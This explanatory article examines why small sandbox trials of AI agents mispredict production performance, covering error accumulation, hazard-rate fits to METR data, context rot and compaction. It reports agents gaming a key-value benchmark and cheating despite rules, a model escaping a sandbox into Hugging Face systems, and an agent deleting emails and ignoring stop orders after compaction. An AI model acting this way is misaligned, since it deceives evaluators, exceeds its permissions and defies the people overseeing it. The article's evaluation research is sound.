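# Why AI agent trials in small sandboxes mispredict behavior at production scale

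## What a small trial and a production deployment of an agent are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task is done or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers' questions and search documents. Before deploying an agent, they usually run a trial, most often a few short tasks in a small, clean copy of the environment where it will work. In production, the agent serves real users on real data, with more records, more tools, longer sessions and far more runs. An agent that did well in the trial sometimes does badly in production, and occasionally the reverse happens.

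### What an agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. It has no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), and it can request a tool but not run one. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database search or a payment system. The harness is the software that carries out the request and returns the result. It also supplies the model's memory and sets its limits. Some engineers call all or part of this software the "scaffold". A step is one action and its result, and a trajectory is the full record of the steps in one run.

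A trial measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from real production requirements, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in one harness and 53.45 in another. A team that changes the harness between trial and release is therefore deploying a different agent from the one it tested.

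Models read text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of a million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. The user's messages, the instructions, the tool descriptions, every tool result and the model's own output all count toward the limit, so the window fills as the agent works, even if the user sends nothing more.

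When the context window is nearly full, compaction replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary so that the session can continue. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to developers. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. A ten-step trial will rarely come near the window's limit, so it may not show how the agent behaves after compaction.

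### A refund agent, small and large

In this invented example, an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop tries the agent on 30 tasks of about 10 steps each, such as reading the complaint, finding the customer, finding the order, checking the policy, issuing the refund and writing a reply. The trial runs in a sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent can act without touching real systems. The sandbox holds 50 made-up customers, and its payment tool moves no money. The agent does well, and the shop connects it to the live business, which has 500,000 customer records, tasks of up to 100 steps and 20,000 sessions a day.

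Four quantities have grown.

| Quantity | What it measures | Trial | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment size | Records, files, tools and connected systems that the agent can meet | 50 customer records | 500,000 customer records |
| Data volume | Text that those records and tools return to the agent | Short, clean entries | Years of orders, emails and staff notes |
| Session length | Steps in one run | About 10 | Up to 100 |
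| Number of runs | Sessions in total | 30, if each task runs once | 20,000 a day |

In production, the longest sessions are ten times as long as in the trial, the customer file is 10,000 times as large, and after a month the agent has run 600,000 times. These quantities grow at very different rates and can also grow independently, so a trial that matches production in one respect can be far off in another. A small firm may have few customers with very complicated complaints, while a large one may have millions who all ask the same simple thing.

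### Why trials stay small

A typical trial holds all four quantities down, and mostly for good reasons.

Trials are small partly because somebody has to build each task and a way of checking it. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get published research software running, has only 51 tasks because each needed a reference installation done by hand and its own checking program. Running the tasks also costs money. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose developers test it repeatedly as it changes. The full benchmark was costly to rerun, and the paper looks for smaller sets of questions that would serve the same purpose faster.

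Safety mainly restricts the environment. Nobody wants an untested agent paying out real money or reading real customers' emails, so the shop has to build a copy, and filling it with half a million believable customers would take a lot of work. A small copy is also easier to grade. With 50 records, a tester can work out exactly what the database should contain after each task, and a short program can check it. Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment because leftovers distort the score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history left by earlier attempts. Starting clean is sound practice for a test, but it removes the kind of leftovers that fill a production environment.

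The invented trial is about the size developers use. Anthropic's guide calls 20 to 50 simple tasks "a great start", and its sample test for a support agent caps the conversation at ten turns and the refund at 100. (The guide uses "trial" more narrowly, for one attempt at one task.) It argues, reasonably, that a small sample is enough early in development because each change to an agent tends to have a large effect. Results from She and Lin also support using fewer tasks. Their method, which adapts the choice of questions to the agent, used 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run, to reproduce the full benchmark's score with an average error of about one percentage point.

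But both arguments are about comparing one version with another on the same kind of task. She and Lin's 200 questions predict the score on the whole benchmark, but that doesn't show whether the benchmark predicts what users will encounter.

The number of runs is the easiest of the four quantities to raise, since automated tests can cover thousands of tasks without affecting users. However, a shop that runs its 30 tasks a thousand times each will learn a lot about how consistently the agent handles them but will still have tested the agent with only 50 customers.

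### How a trial can mislead

The simplest misprediction is a wrong success rate. Suppose the refund agent completes 27 of its 30 trial tasks. The shop expects it to complete 90% of tasks in production, but it completes 70%.

A trial can also rank two agents in the wrong order, which matters even to a team that may not care about the exact rate. Anthropic's guide recounts that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found faulty tasks in its time-horizon benchmark, which rates agents by how long the tasks they complete would take a person. The instructions asked for a certain score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions lost to models that ignored the stated goal. In a case closer to the question of scale, *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that an agent rewrote one component of an image-recognition system, and the component ran much faster when tested alone.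 Putting it back made the full system slower, because the isolated test had measured it under memory conditions that did not carry over. That test measured the agent's code rather than the agent, but anyone using it to rank candidates would have picked the wrong one.

A trial can also miss a kind of behavior altogether. For example, if no two of its 50 invented customers share a name, the trial cannot show whether the agent would confuse two customers with the same name and refund the wrong one, even if the agent scores perfectly. This failure is the hardest to notice from inside the trial because none of the results look wrong.

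Trials sometimes make an agent look less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. Then a researcher at Anthropic found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. That error was unrelated to scale. A trial's surroundings can also make an agent behave worse than it would in production. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) reports that coding agents cut corners by skipping authentication and simplifying error handling when their working folder has a name like "test", "demo" or "poc" (for proof of concept). The article gives no figures, and it adds that a specific enough prompt usually overrides the folder's name. It also notes that developers' own machines often have software that flags an agent's mistakes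 as it writes, which a bare test machine may lack.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, offer a way to sort these failures. They say that any test checks a system against written requirements, under a model of the environment, which here means a set of assumptions about the world, not a language model. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the test assumes and the conditions the system will face. The paper is about software that agents write, but the distinction applies equally well to an agent on trial.

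Their main example comes from an earlier project, which Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe first-hand in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. They had AI agents build a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a key and returns it on request, and then revise it repeatedly to make it faster. After about twelve rounds without progress, its speed jumped roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark used a fixed formula to make each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this and written a program that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. The recomputed values were correct, so the program passed the correctness checks even though it no longer stored the data.

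Krentsel and colleagues interpret the case as having both gaps. The specification did not require the store to keep whatever its users supply, and the tests used predictable values, whereas real values are arbitrary.

Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's notes on a talk by Stoica, disputes that the first omission was natural. Stoica asked the audience whether they would think to specify that a store must actually store values. The blogger, who works on formal specification, answers "Yes, I totally would", and counts it among the first things to write. That is fair for databases, because engineers have had decades to learn what to specify. It is less convincing for a refund desk. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a manager may see the need for human approval only after the agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

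The model gap arguably mattered more. Liu and colleagues' checks already required a read to return the last value written, so with unpredictable values the trick would have failed without any new requirement. One of their remedies is to add hidden randomness to the test data.

Most of the difference between the refund trial and the refund desk is also model gap, because 50 tidy records stand in for 500,000 untidy ones. Wrong assumptions about things other than data can cause this gap too. In July 2026, evaluators assumed a sandbox was sealed, but an OpenAI model found a flaw in it, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Growth also widens the requirement gap, because more sessions bring more cases that nobody has decided how to handle. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world no test before release can certify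 that either gap is closed, partly because many real conditions are too costly, slow or risky to try out. A team can still narrow the gaps, and it helps to know how scale changes an agent's behavior.

### Four explanations

The first explanation is that errors accumulate. If every step carries a small chance of a mistake, a task with more steps is less likely to come out right, even if the agent is just as reliable at each step. The second is that the agent gets worse as instructions, history and tool results fill its context window. The third is that the larger environment presents a different task, with more similar-looking records, more tools to choose between and more ways to go wrong. The last is that small trials usually miss rare behavior. Behavior that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will almost certainly not appear in 30 runs, but at 20,000 sessions a day it will occur about twice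 daily.

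## The view that small errors add up over many steps

Suppose the refund agent's tasks are longer in production than in the trial, but nothing else changes. The records are just as clean, and the context window never comes close to full. On the view that errors accumulate, the agent will still do worse, by an amount we can calculate with simple arithmetic.

Let r be the per-step reliability, the probability that the agent carries out one step correctly, given that the earlier steps went right. Let H be the task length, the number of dependent steps that must all go right for the task to succeed. If the steps are independent, in the sense that r stays the same however far the agent has come, the chance of getting two steps right is r × r, the chance of getting three right is r × r × r, and so on up to the whole task:

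success = r^H

An agent with r = 0.99 makes one mistake per hundred steps on average. It completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 500-step tasks. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it would need an r of about 0.999, which means making a tenth as many mistakes.

These two agents are hard to distinguish in a short trial. On 30 tasks of 10 steps, the agent with r = 0.99 will complete about 27, and the one with r = 0.999 will usually complete all 30. A gap of three tasks could easily be due to chance. On 100-step refunds, the same two agents complete 37% and 90%. This can happen even when the trial is well designed and both agents are as reliable at each step in production as they were in the trial.

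### An agent's half-life

A half-life is another way to express the same idea. With r = 0.99, the chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps, a quarter at 138 and an eighth at 207. A half-life exists when the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given survival so far, is constant. This means an agent at step 60 is as likely to fail on its next step as it was at the start.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this idea to data from METR. METR worked out how long a person takes to do each of 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and recorded how often various agents completed them. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Ord therefore measured task length in human minutes rather than in steps.

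METR had fitted a two-parameter S-shaped curve, the log-logistic, to each agent's results. Ord drew an exponential curve, which has only one parameter, over METR's chart for six agents. He judged that it fitted roughly as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others, and preferred it because it was simpler. He did not run a formal test but said one should be done.

If the half-life model holds, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. Higher reliability therefore requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so under the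 model its horizon would be 19 minutes at 80% reliability and less than one minute at 99%.

METR's estimate for that agent at 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a half-life model predicts they would be about three times shorter. METR had too little data to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence, so the 99% figure was an extrapolation.

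Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to follow a different curve. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% at 12 hours, but people still completed more than 20%.

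### Replies and refits

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, Jacob Hilton proposed a model in which the hardest subtask determines whether an agent succeeds. Longer tasks have more subtasks, so they are more likely to include an especially hard one. Success rates fall more slowly with task length in this model than in Ord's half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 9% of ten-hour tasks in Hilton's model and 0.1% in Ord's. Hilton found that his model explained the data about as well as Ord's. Ord answered that the constant hazard rate was a first approximation and a null hypothesis, and that he expected someone to find a better model eventually.

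Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter for how the hazard changes as a task goes on. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, a value below 1 means it falls, and a value above 1 means it rises. Every agent had a value below 1. The best agents were between about 0.6 and 0.9, and people were at 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard. He concluded that agents do better than the model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

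The shorter tasks matter more to a refund desk, which needs something like 99% reliability and has little use for a 50% horizon. The data are almost no help in estimating a 99% horizon. Hamilton found the Weibull curve better for seven models and the logistic better for seven others, but Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the log-logistic. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared a wider set of curves on tasks not used to fit them. Several did about equally well, and reasonable alternatives raised the 80% horizons of recent models by as much as 100%.

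### Easy and hard tasks together

The hazard may fall in data like METR's because the tasks differ in difficulty, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper. A falling hazard therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

If half of a shop's refunds are easy, with r = 0.999, and half are hard, with r = 0.90, the mean r is 0.9495.

| | 8 steps | 100 steps |
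|---|---|---|
| Easy half (r = 0.999) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hard half (r = 0.90) | 0.43 | Under 0.001 |
| Actual average success | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Prediction from the mean r | 0.66 | Under 0.01 |

Using the mean r slightly underestimates success at 8 steps, but at 100 steps it gives a success rate near zero for an agent that completes nearly half its tasks. Estimating r from the trial's score does not help much, since 0.71 at 8 steps implies an r of about 0.958 and a success rate of 1.4% at 100 steps. Runs on hard tasks fail early, so those still going after 50 steps are nearly all on easy tasks. The average hazard therefore falls as the runs go on, although it is constant within each task.

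Real tasks do seem to vary this much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an agent as an average task 4.7 times as long. A statistician who works with METR objected in the comments that Moss had inflated the spread by including tasks whose human times were only estimates. Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

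Zhao (2026) proved this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Any Weibull curve with a parameter below 1, which is what Hamilton found for every agent, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a parameter of 0.53, which would look like a steeply falling hazard. So the evidence that persuaded Ord to give up the half-life does not show that hazards fall within a task.

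Zhao then used the repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, a model is as likely to pass a task twice as to pass a task of the same kind that is twice as long, since both require the same number of correct steps. Comparing how often models pass a task twice with how often they pass a longer one once therefore indicates whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task. No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling hazard, and the estimates for all five leading models in the older data release pointed to a rising one.

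That last result is fragile. In the newer release, it held for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the strictest way, and for none of ten when only tasks that people had completed while being timed were included. It also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Human time is only a rough proxy for the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 human minutes and climbs steadily after that. If difficulty grows faster than human time, the hazard will seem to rise even if agents fail at a constant rate per step.

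### Extrapolating from a short trial

The shop can borrow Zhao's idea and run each 10-step task ten times. The share of tasks that the agent gets right all ten times estimates its success rate on 100-step tasks. Unlike a calculation from the average r, this estimate stays correct however much the tasks differ, because it averages over them only at the end.

Extrapolating from short tasks to long ones assumes a constant hazard and independent runs. If Zhao's estimates for the leading agents are right, ten clean runs would correspond to a task only about three times as long. The method also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, which is often the weakest assumption. A complaint that takes 100 steps may take that many because it is hard. In the example above, a trial with only easy refunds would score 99% at 8 steps and lead the shop to expect 90% at 100 steps, but the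 success rate in production would be 45%. With a mixed trial, the same kind of extrapolation was far too pessimistic. An estimate based on the average from short tasks can therefore be too high or too low, and the shop has to know something about the mix of tasks to guess which.

### Agents that repair their mistakes

The formula r^H treats every mistake as final. Agents do sometimes notice that something has gone wrong and fix it. As a simple model, suppose that the agent repairs each mistake with probability q before it does lasting damage, and that any mistake left unrepaired sinks the task. A step then goes fatally wrong with probability (1 − r)(1 − q), and

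success = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)]^H

For an agent with r = 0.99, this gives the following success rates.

| Share of mistakes repaired (q) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

If an agent fixes half its mistakes, the half-life (the number of steps over which its chance of success halves) roughly doubles, and if it fixes 90%, the half-life grows about tenfold. The chance of success still falls by a constant proportion with every step. A short trial also provides little evidence about q, the share of mistakes the agent fixes, because the agent makes few mistakes to repair.

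The middle rows are close to what researchers have measured. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in the logs of agents that worked in desktop programs and on websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors, typically within two or three steps. In the desktop set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. At the low end, *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired 18.74% of its erroneous steps.

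Duan and colleagues also provide a rough check on the assumption that one unrepaired mistake makes a task fail. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none, as the model predicts. But agents still completed about a fifth of the tasks that had unrepaired errors, so some mistakes are harmless. The value of q also varies. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types.

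The value of q depends heavily on whether anything alerts the agent to its mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a well-known finding that models asked to correct their own reasoning without an outside signal do not reliably improve it and can make it worse. If the refund agent misspells a customer's name, the search returns no results and the agent will probably try again. If it refunds the wrong customer, the money goes out and the payment tool returns a normal confirmation, so q is close to zero for that kind of mistake.

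An alert doesn't guarantee that an agent will correct an error, either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where 95 failed runs went wrong. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that an early mistake can persist for a long time. In another case the paper describes, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

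That case also shows how H can be mismeasured, since the task did not require 81 steps of waiting. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a team that counts the steps in its logs will also count steps caused by errors.

Developers can build error recovery into the harness. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment, so that the agent can go back and try again with what it learned. This achieved higher success rates than the methods they compared it with. But checkpoints cannot reverse a payment that has already been sent, and Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs.

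Checking every step can keep small errors from adding up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a puzzle with 20 disks into single moves and had models vote on each one. The system made more than a million dependent moves without an error. Voting works by lowering the error rate at each step. If three independent attempts at a step each have r = 0.99, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a 100-step task succeeds 97% of the time. A refund dispute doesn't divide neatly into small moves with right answers, as the puzzle does, and voting won't correct a misreading of the policy that the model repeats on every attempt.

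### When reliability changes within a run

The formula also assumes that r stays constant throughout a run. If reliability falls during a run, a short trial covers only the most reliable part. Suppose the refund agent's error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a step, reaching about 3% at step 100. It will complete about 90% of 10-step tasks, as it would with a steady 1% error rate, but only 13% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. An agent might deteriorate like this because it builds on its own earlier mistakes or because its context fills up.

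Long tasks may also be easier than r^H suggests because reliability differs from step to step. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a well-known version of the accumulation argument, which holds that a model with a 1% error rate per token will get a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time. The paper argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, and that the other tokens become nearly error-free as context builds up. Its argument is about text, but something similar is plausible for agents. A 100-step refund may contain only a handful of decisions that matter, such as which customer to refund, for which order and how much, with routine lookups in between. In that case H should count decisions rather than steps, and a task with ten times as many steps may not have ten times as many decisions.

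### What accumulation predicts

With these amendments the view can fit almost any curve, so it needs a prediction that could fail. Its basic form provides one, because r^H includes neither the number of tokens in the context nor the number of records in the environment. If a trial kept the shop at the same 50 customers, cleared the context after each step except for what the next step needs, and changed only the number of dependent steps, success should still fall by the same proportion with each added step, which the other explanations give no reason to expect.

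METR's data cannot settle the question, because its longer tasks usually also have longer contexts and no task appears at more than one length. Zhao cites controlled experiments, including those of Sinha and colleagues, as the direct way to study what happens within a task. In Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a steady proportional decline fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a certain length and then collapsed.

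## The view that a filling context makes the agent worse

On the second view, long sessions go wrong because text accumulates in the context window. If so, an agent should do worse on the same ten-step task when the window starts nearly full than when it starts empty. A typical trial starts each task with an empty window and finishes long before the window fills, so it would test the agent under the most favorable conditions.

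*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes two constraints on an agent. The size of the context window is a hard limit. The softer constraint is that a model reasons less well as its input grows, which can start long before the window is full. This decline is context pressure, which engineers often call "context rot".

### How a session fills

The refund agent's context window starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the customer's complaint. Each step adds more text, and the harness sends all of it to the model again at the next step.

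Suppose a step adds 2,000 tokens on average, and a row from the customer database takes 60.

| What happens | Steps | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| A refund in the trial | 10 | 20,000 |
| A long refund in production | 100 | 200,000 |
| An even longer session | 150 | 300,000 |
| One search that returns 20 rows | 1 | 1,200 |
| One search that returns 5,000 rows | 1 | 300,000 |

The long refund would fill a 200,000-token window by itself. A single careless search that returned 5,000 rows would overflow it. That can't happen in the trial, because a sandbox with 50 customers doesn't have 5,000 rows.

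Real sessions get this long. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks. The total presumably counts text again each time the model rereads it. If so, its context averaged about 52,000 tokens per turn.

### Finding one fact among similar ones

A fuller window makes the right fact harder to pick out, especially when the window also contains near-duplicates of it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this on 18 models by hiding one sentence in a text and asking about it, varying the amount of surrounding text while keeping the question and answer the same. One question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate. Some tests added distractors, which were similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as advice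 from a college professor or advice from the classmate that the speaker no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer texts. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and answer were less similar in wording and meaning, although the better models handled the same pairs well in short texts.

Chroma also gave models 306 questions about past conversations, first with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and then with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better on the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved results on both versions but didn't close the gap. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when they were unsure. At a refund desk, declining does less harm than paying the wrong customer. Chroma works on retrieval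 software, so it has some interest in showing that long contexts are a problem, but it published its code.

On simple lookups, the amount of text and what it resembles now seem to matter more than where the fact sits. In 2023, researchers reported that models used facts at the beginning and end of a long input better than facts in the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". But Chroma found no notable difference when it placed its sentence at 11 different positions.

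### Length without distraction

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do worse in long contexts only because they fail to find the information they need. The researchers took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put filler between the facts and the question, and separately checked whether the model could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

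Accuracy still dropped substantially when Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank spaces. They then masked the filler completely, so that two small open models could attend only to the facts and the question. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Only the distance between the facts and the question had changed, and the paper links its effect to a bias that models acquire in training.

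Larger commercial models held up better. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and nothing on adding up variables, and Gemini 2.0 got slightly better at the arithmetic. But one Claude model fell from 82% to about 15% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have stopped answering in the expected form. None of these models is current, so the experiment is better evidence that length alone can hurt performance than of how much it does so now.

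### Irrelevant material in agents' own sessions

The researchers in these experiments wrote the filler, but an agent fills its own context window. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories to see how that goes wrong. Three models each attempted ten office-style tasks 30 times. Each run began with under 3,000 tokens in the window and could last at most 20 rounds.

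In one task, the agent had to find the total revenue from a group of orders, which required three of the database's six tables. The orders table already gave the value of each order, but all three models sometimes multiplied those values by base prices from a table they did not need. DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three, failed 10 of its 30 attempts, all for this reason. Roig likens this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that anything shown on stage must be used. The same model got all 30 attempts right on a spreadsheet task where three of the four files were irrelevant, so irrelevant material seems to do the most harm when it looks usable.

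Recent material can also lead an agent to disregard an early instruction. Llama 4 Maverick's instructions gave the exact location for some new folders. While trying to fix an error, it looked up its current directory, then kept trying to create the folders there until it ran out of rounds.

On a task with four spreadsheets, Maverick failed 28 of 30 attempts. In 14 of those failures, it produced repetitive, meaningless text while debugging its code. In other tasks, this happened after the agent pasted a whole file into a program, but Roig found no clear trigger in this one. DeepSeek often pasted in whole files and still succeeded.

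Keeping the context small can also cause failures. On the four-spreadsheet task, all ten of DeepSeek's failures came from reading too little. It previewed a few lines of each file and guessed the rest, such as which region names the data used.

These runs were short and the models were not using their reasoning modes, so Roig's study is weak evidence about what happens at 200,000 tokens. It does show that some of the damage depends on what the window contains rather than how full it is. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found a similar effect in longer contexts. Accuracy dropped sharply as episodes grew, but even at the same total length, models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs. A team that pads its trial with harmless text to reach a realistic token count may therefore still overestimate how well its agent will perform.

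### Conversations that reveal the task piece by piece

A customer rarely explains everything in the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message brought scores back to 95% of the original, so splitting the instructions accounted for little of the drop.

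The average doesn't show that the models also became less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The models' near-best scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between their near-best and near-worst scores on the same instruction more than doubled. A trial that runs each task once could easily miss the wider gap.

Most of these conversations were short, and performance dropped even with only two messages, so a full context window can't be the cause. Models guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on that answer, which was still in the context, even after the user had supplied the facts. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59 to 65, still far below the 93 it scored with complete instructions.

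*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. It reports a method that substantially reduces the drop. Roig raised DeepSeek's score on one task from 53% to 87.5% by telling it to inspect the database first and to answer 0 if a company was missing, which fits this explanation. If Liu and colleagues are right, the problem may be easier to fix than it looked, but the trial would still mislead the shop if its invented customers state their whole case in the first message.

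### What compaction loses

If a compaction summary omits something, the agent loses it for the rest of the session unless it can find it elsewhere. Compaction can happen well before the context window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. At 2,000 tokens a step, an agent reaches the higher range between the 25th and 50th steps. The shop's ten-step trial would end before that range, but the agent's context would be compacted at least once during the longest refunds.

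In February 2026 this happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until told to. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue explained that this had worked on a "toy inbox", but "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost the instruction. It deleted hundreds of emails and ignored repeated orders to stop, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

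Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar case 100 times with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails without approval before compaction, which took place at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards it did so in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. The comparison is imperfect because the agent received a nudge such as "continue" only after compaction. Even so, the agent never broke the instruction while its context grew to 100,000 tokens, which suggests that losing the instruction did more harm than burying it under other text.

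Wang and colleagues then inserted constraints of this kind into long histories and summarized them with several compaction methods. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Most of the summarizing models were small, and results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best case and under 7% in its worst. On one set of agent sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of constraints when compacting at 10,000 tokens, but the share fell steadily as the history grew to 100,000. A team that tests compaction by forcing it early in a short trial will therefore probably overestimate how many constraints survive in longer runs.

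### When the score stays the same

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that compaction is now fairly harmless, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran models from 2026 on long research and programming tasks and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, the threshold made no measurable difference to the score. GPT-5.4 did not get worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 at reproducing research papers with compaction at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more.

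But the summaries in the same runs left out some of the agents' rules. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted about one of the three on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing, even though the summarizing prompt explicitly said to keep constraints. Each summary was based on the one before, so a lost rule never came back. The missing rules do not explain the cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction.

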